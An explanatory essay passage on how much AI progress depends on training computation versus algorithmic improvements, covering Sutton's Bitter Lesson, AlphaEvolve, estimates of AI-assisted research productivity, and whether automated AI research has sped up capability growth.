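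For forecasts, the important question is what would happen if computation stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues compare two simple models. In the usual one, capability is A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training computation. In the other, an extreme case of dependence on scale, capability is T times the smaller of A and T. If A and T are both 1,000, capability is a million in either model. Raising A to a million while T stays at 1,000 increases capability to a billion in the first model but changes nothing in the second, because there is too little computation to exploit the better algorithms.

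Cunningham and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that progress would stop so completely if computation stopped growing. Developers may have found methods that work well in large runs because they were planning large runs. Without that growth, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of the computation they have, as university researchers with small budgets already do.

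### Sutton, Legg and the price of an experiment

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of learning by trial and error, gave the best-known argument for the importance of computation in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. From 70 years of AI research, he concluded that general methods that can use more computation eventually work best by a large margin. Researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of chess, Go, speech or vision into their programs. This helped at first, but progress levelled off, and simpler methods based on search and learning overtook these programs as computation became cheaper.

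The Transformer fits this pattern, since it looks moderately better than the LSTM in small runs and is far better in large ones. But LSTMs are general learning methods too, with no more built-in grammar than Transformers. If the extrapolation is right, an LSTM would need about 1,300 times the computation to match a typical 2023 Transformer. Sutton's lesson is a good reason to distrust hand-built knowledge, but researchers can't use it to decide which general method to scale up.

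Legg made a more modest claim, quoted in the 2012 exchange, that more computing power lets people search more widely for good algorithms and get by with less efficient ones. The same extrapolation gives an idea of how long progress would have taken with less efficient algorithms. At fourfold growth a year, a 1,300-fold increase in computation takes just over five years. So if nobody had invented the Transformer or corrected the balance between network and data, LSTMs could have reached the level of 2023 around 2028, provided that budgets kept growing. Five years is a long delay for an industry, but it does little to weaken the 2012 argument, which is only that AI is a matter of time.

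Researchers need computation to recognise a good algorithm as well as to find one. An idea whose advantage appears only in large runs will look unremarkable in a small test. Training GPT-2 to reason at length, for example, would probably have been a waste of time, however well it was done. The opposite also happens, and Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

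According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly shaped a public product.

This matters for automating AI research. If a thousand automated researchers could make up for limited computation by designing better experiments, progress could accelerate on existing hardware, but if every idea needs a test that uses a lot of computation, most ideas would have to wait for computing time. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far researchers and experimental computation can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

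A central difficulty is that nobody outside the companies knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Recent estimates put the growth of full runs at fivefold a year and that of the chip supply at 3.3-fold. If a convincing test needs 1% of the computation of a full run, a developer whose stock of chips keeps pace with the supply can run a third fewer tests each year. If small tests remain informative as full runs grow, it can run 3.3 times as many. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could find out by giving its teams randomly chosen numbers of researchers and amounts of computation. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computation, or both.

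### Algorithms found by AI

AI systems have begun to find improvements themselves. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method from 1969 takes 49. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips and made a frequently used piece of the training code for Google's Gemini models 23% faster, cutting total training time by 1%. For comparison, if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, the field gains 1% about every three days.

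The step from 23% to 1% illustrates a general limit. If two parts of training use equal amounts of computation and AI improves only one, training will still need at least half as much computation as before. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to cause "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the parts that AI can't improve account for most of the computation. They expect the largest gains where a computer can check a result with little computation, such as the speed of a piece of code. A new network design is harder to check, since its value may show only in a large training run.

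Genewein and colleagues list more spectacular results from 2026, such as claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which have no practical use at any input size a computer could handle. Such mathematical breakthroughs are evidence of ability, but they don't make the next model cheaper to train.

The companies' own reports are more directly relevant, though they are hard to check. Cunningham and colleagues relate that Anthropic found its models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, though the models still did poorly at complex debugging. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive. Anthropic also compared the model's decisions about what to try next in research with those of its human researchers. The model's were better 64% of the time, up from 50% for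 models released in 2025. Each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of progress.

Outside measurements show smaller effects. In a survey by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, technical workers estimated their own gains at 1.4 to 2 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, merged code representing a very large amount of work on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later.

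METR also tested how much more progress AI agents make when more money is spent on them, using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors need roughly $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement in speed. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but made almost no further progress after a few thousand dollars per run. This is evidence against the idea that buying more AI labour yields proportionally more algorithmic progress.

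### Whether the pace has picked up

If AI speeds up the research that improves AI, progress could in principle accelerate without any additional people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the effect would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and reason as follows:

1. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises a model's index by about 4.5 points, judging by how the index has risen with training computation.
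2. In recent years, algorithmic efficiency and research effort both grew about threefold a year. To keep progress at a constant rate, research effort therefore has to double each time efficiency doubles.
3. For AI alone to supply that doubling, 4.5 points on the index must double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was still doubtful whether AI helped programmers. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, the gain is about 9% per point, because 1.09¹⁶ is about 4. That is below the threshold, so without more people or chips each doubling of efficiency would take longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they think the gain per point has been rising, and they don't rule out that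 it will pass the threshold soon.

The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, while research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7% under the same formula, and a fourfold gain in productivity would exceed it. A twofold gain, the top of METR's survey range, is 4.4% per point and falls short at either rate of progress. Research effort may also be more than tripling each year now. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again.

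There is no clear sign that the overall pace of progress has doubled for a sustained period. If training computation grows four- to fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the relation in step 1 predicts a rise of 16 to 18 points a year on the index. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet but appeared more than a year later, so the gain was no faster than predicted. At double the pace, it would have been at least 32 points. This comparison covers only one company's models, and Opus 4.8 was not the strongest of them. The index also doesn't show where a gain came from. If training computation hardly grew in that period, as Ho's remark about the preceding year suggests, the same 16 points would require a roughly 12-fold improvement in algorithms and data. Better methods could therefore have made up for slower growth in computation while the overall pace looked unchanged.
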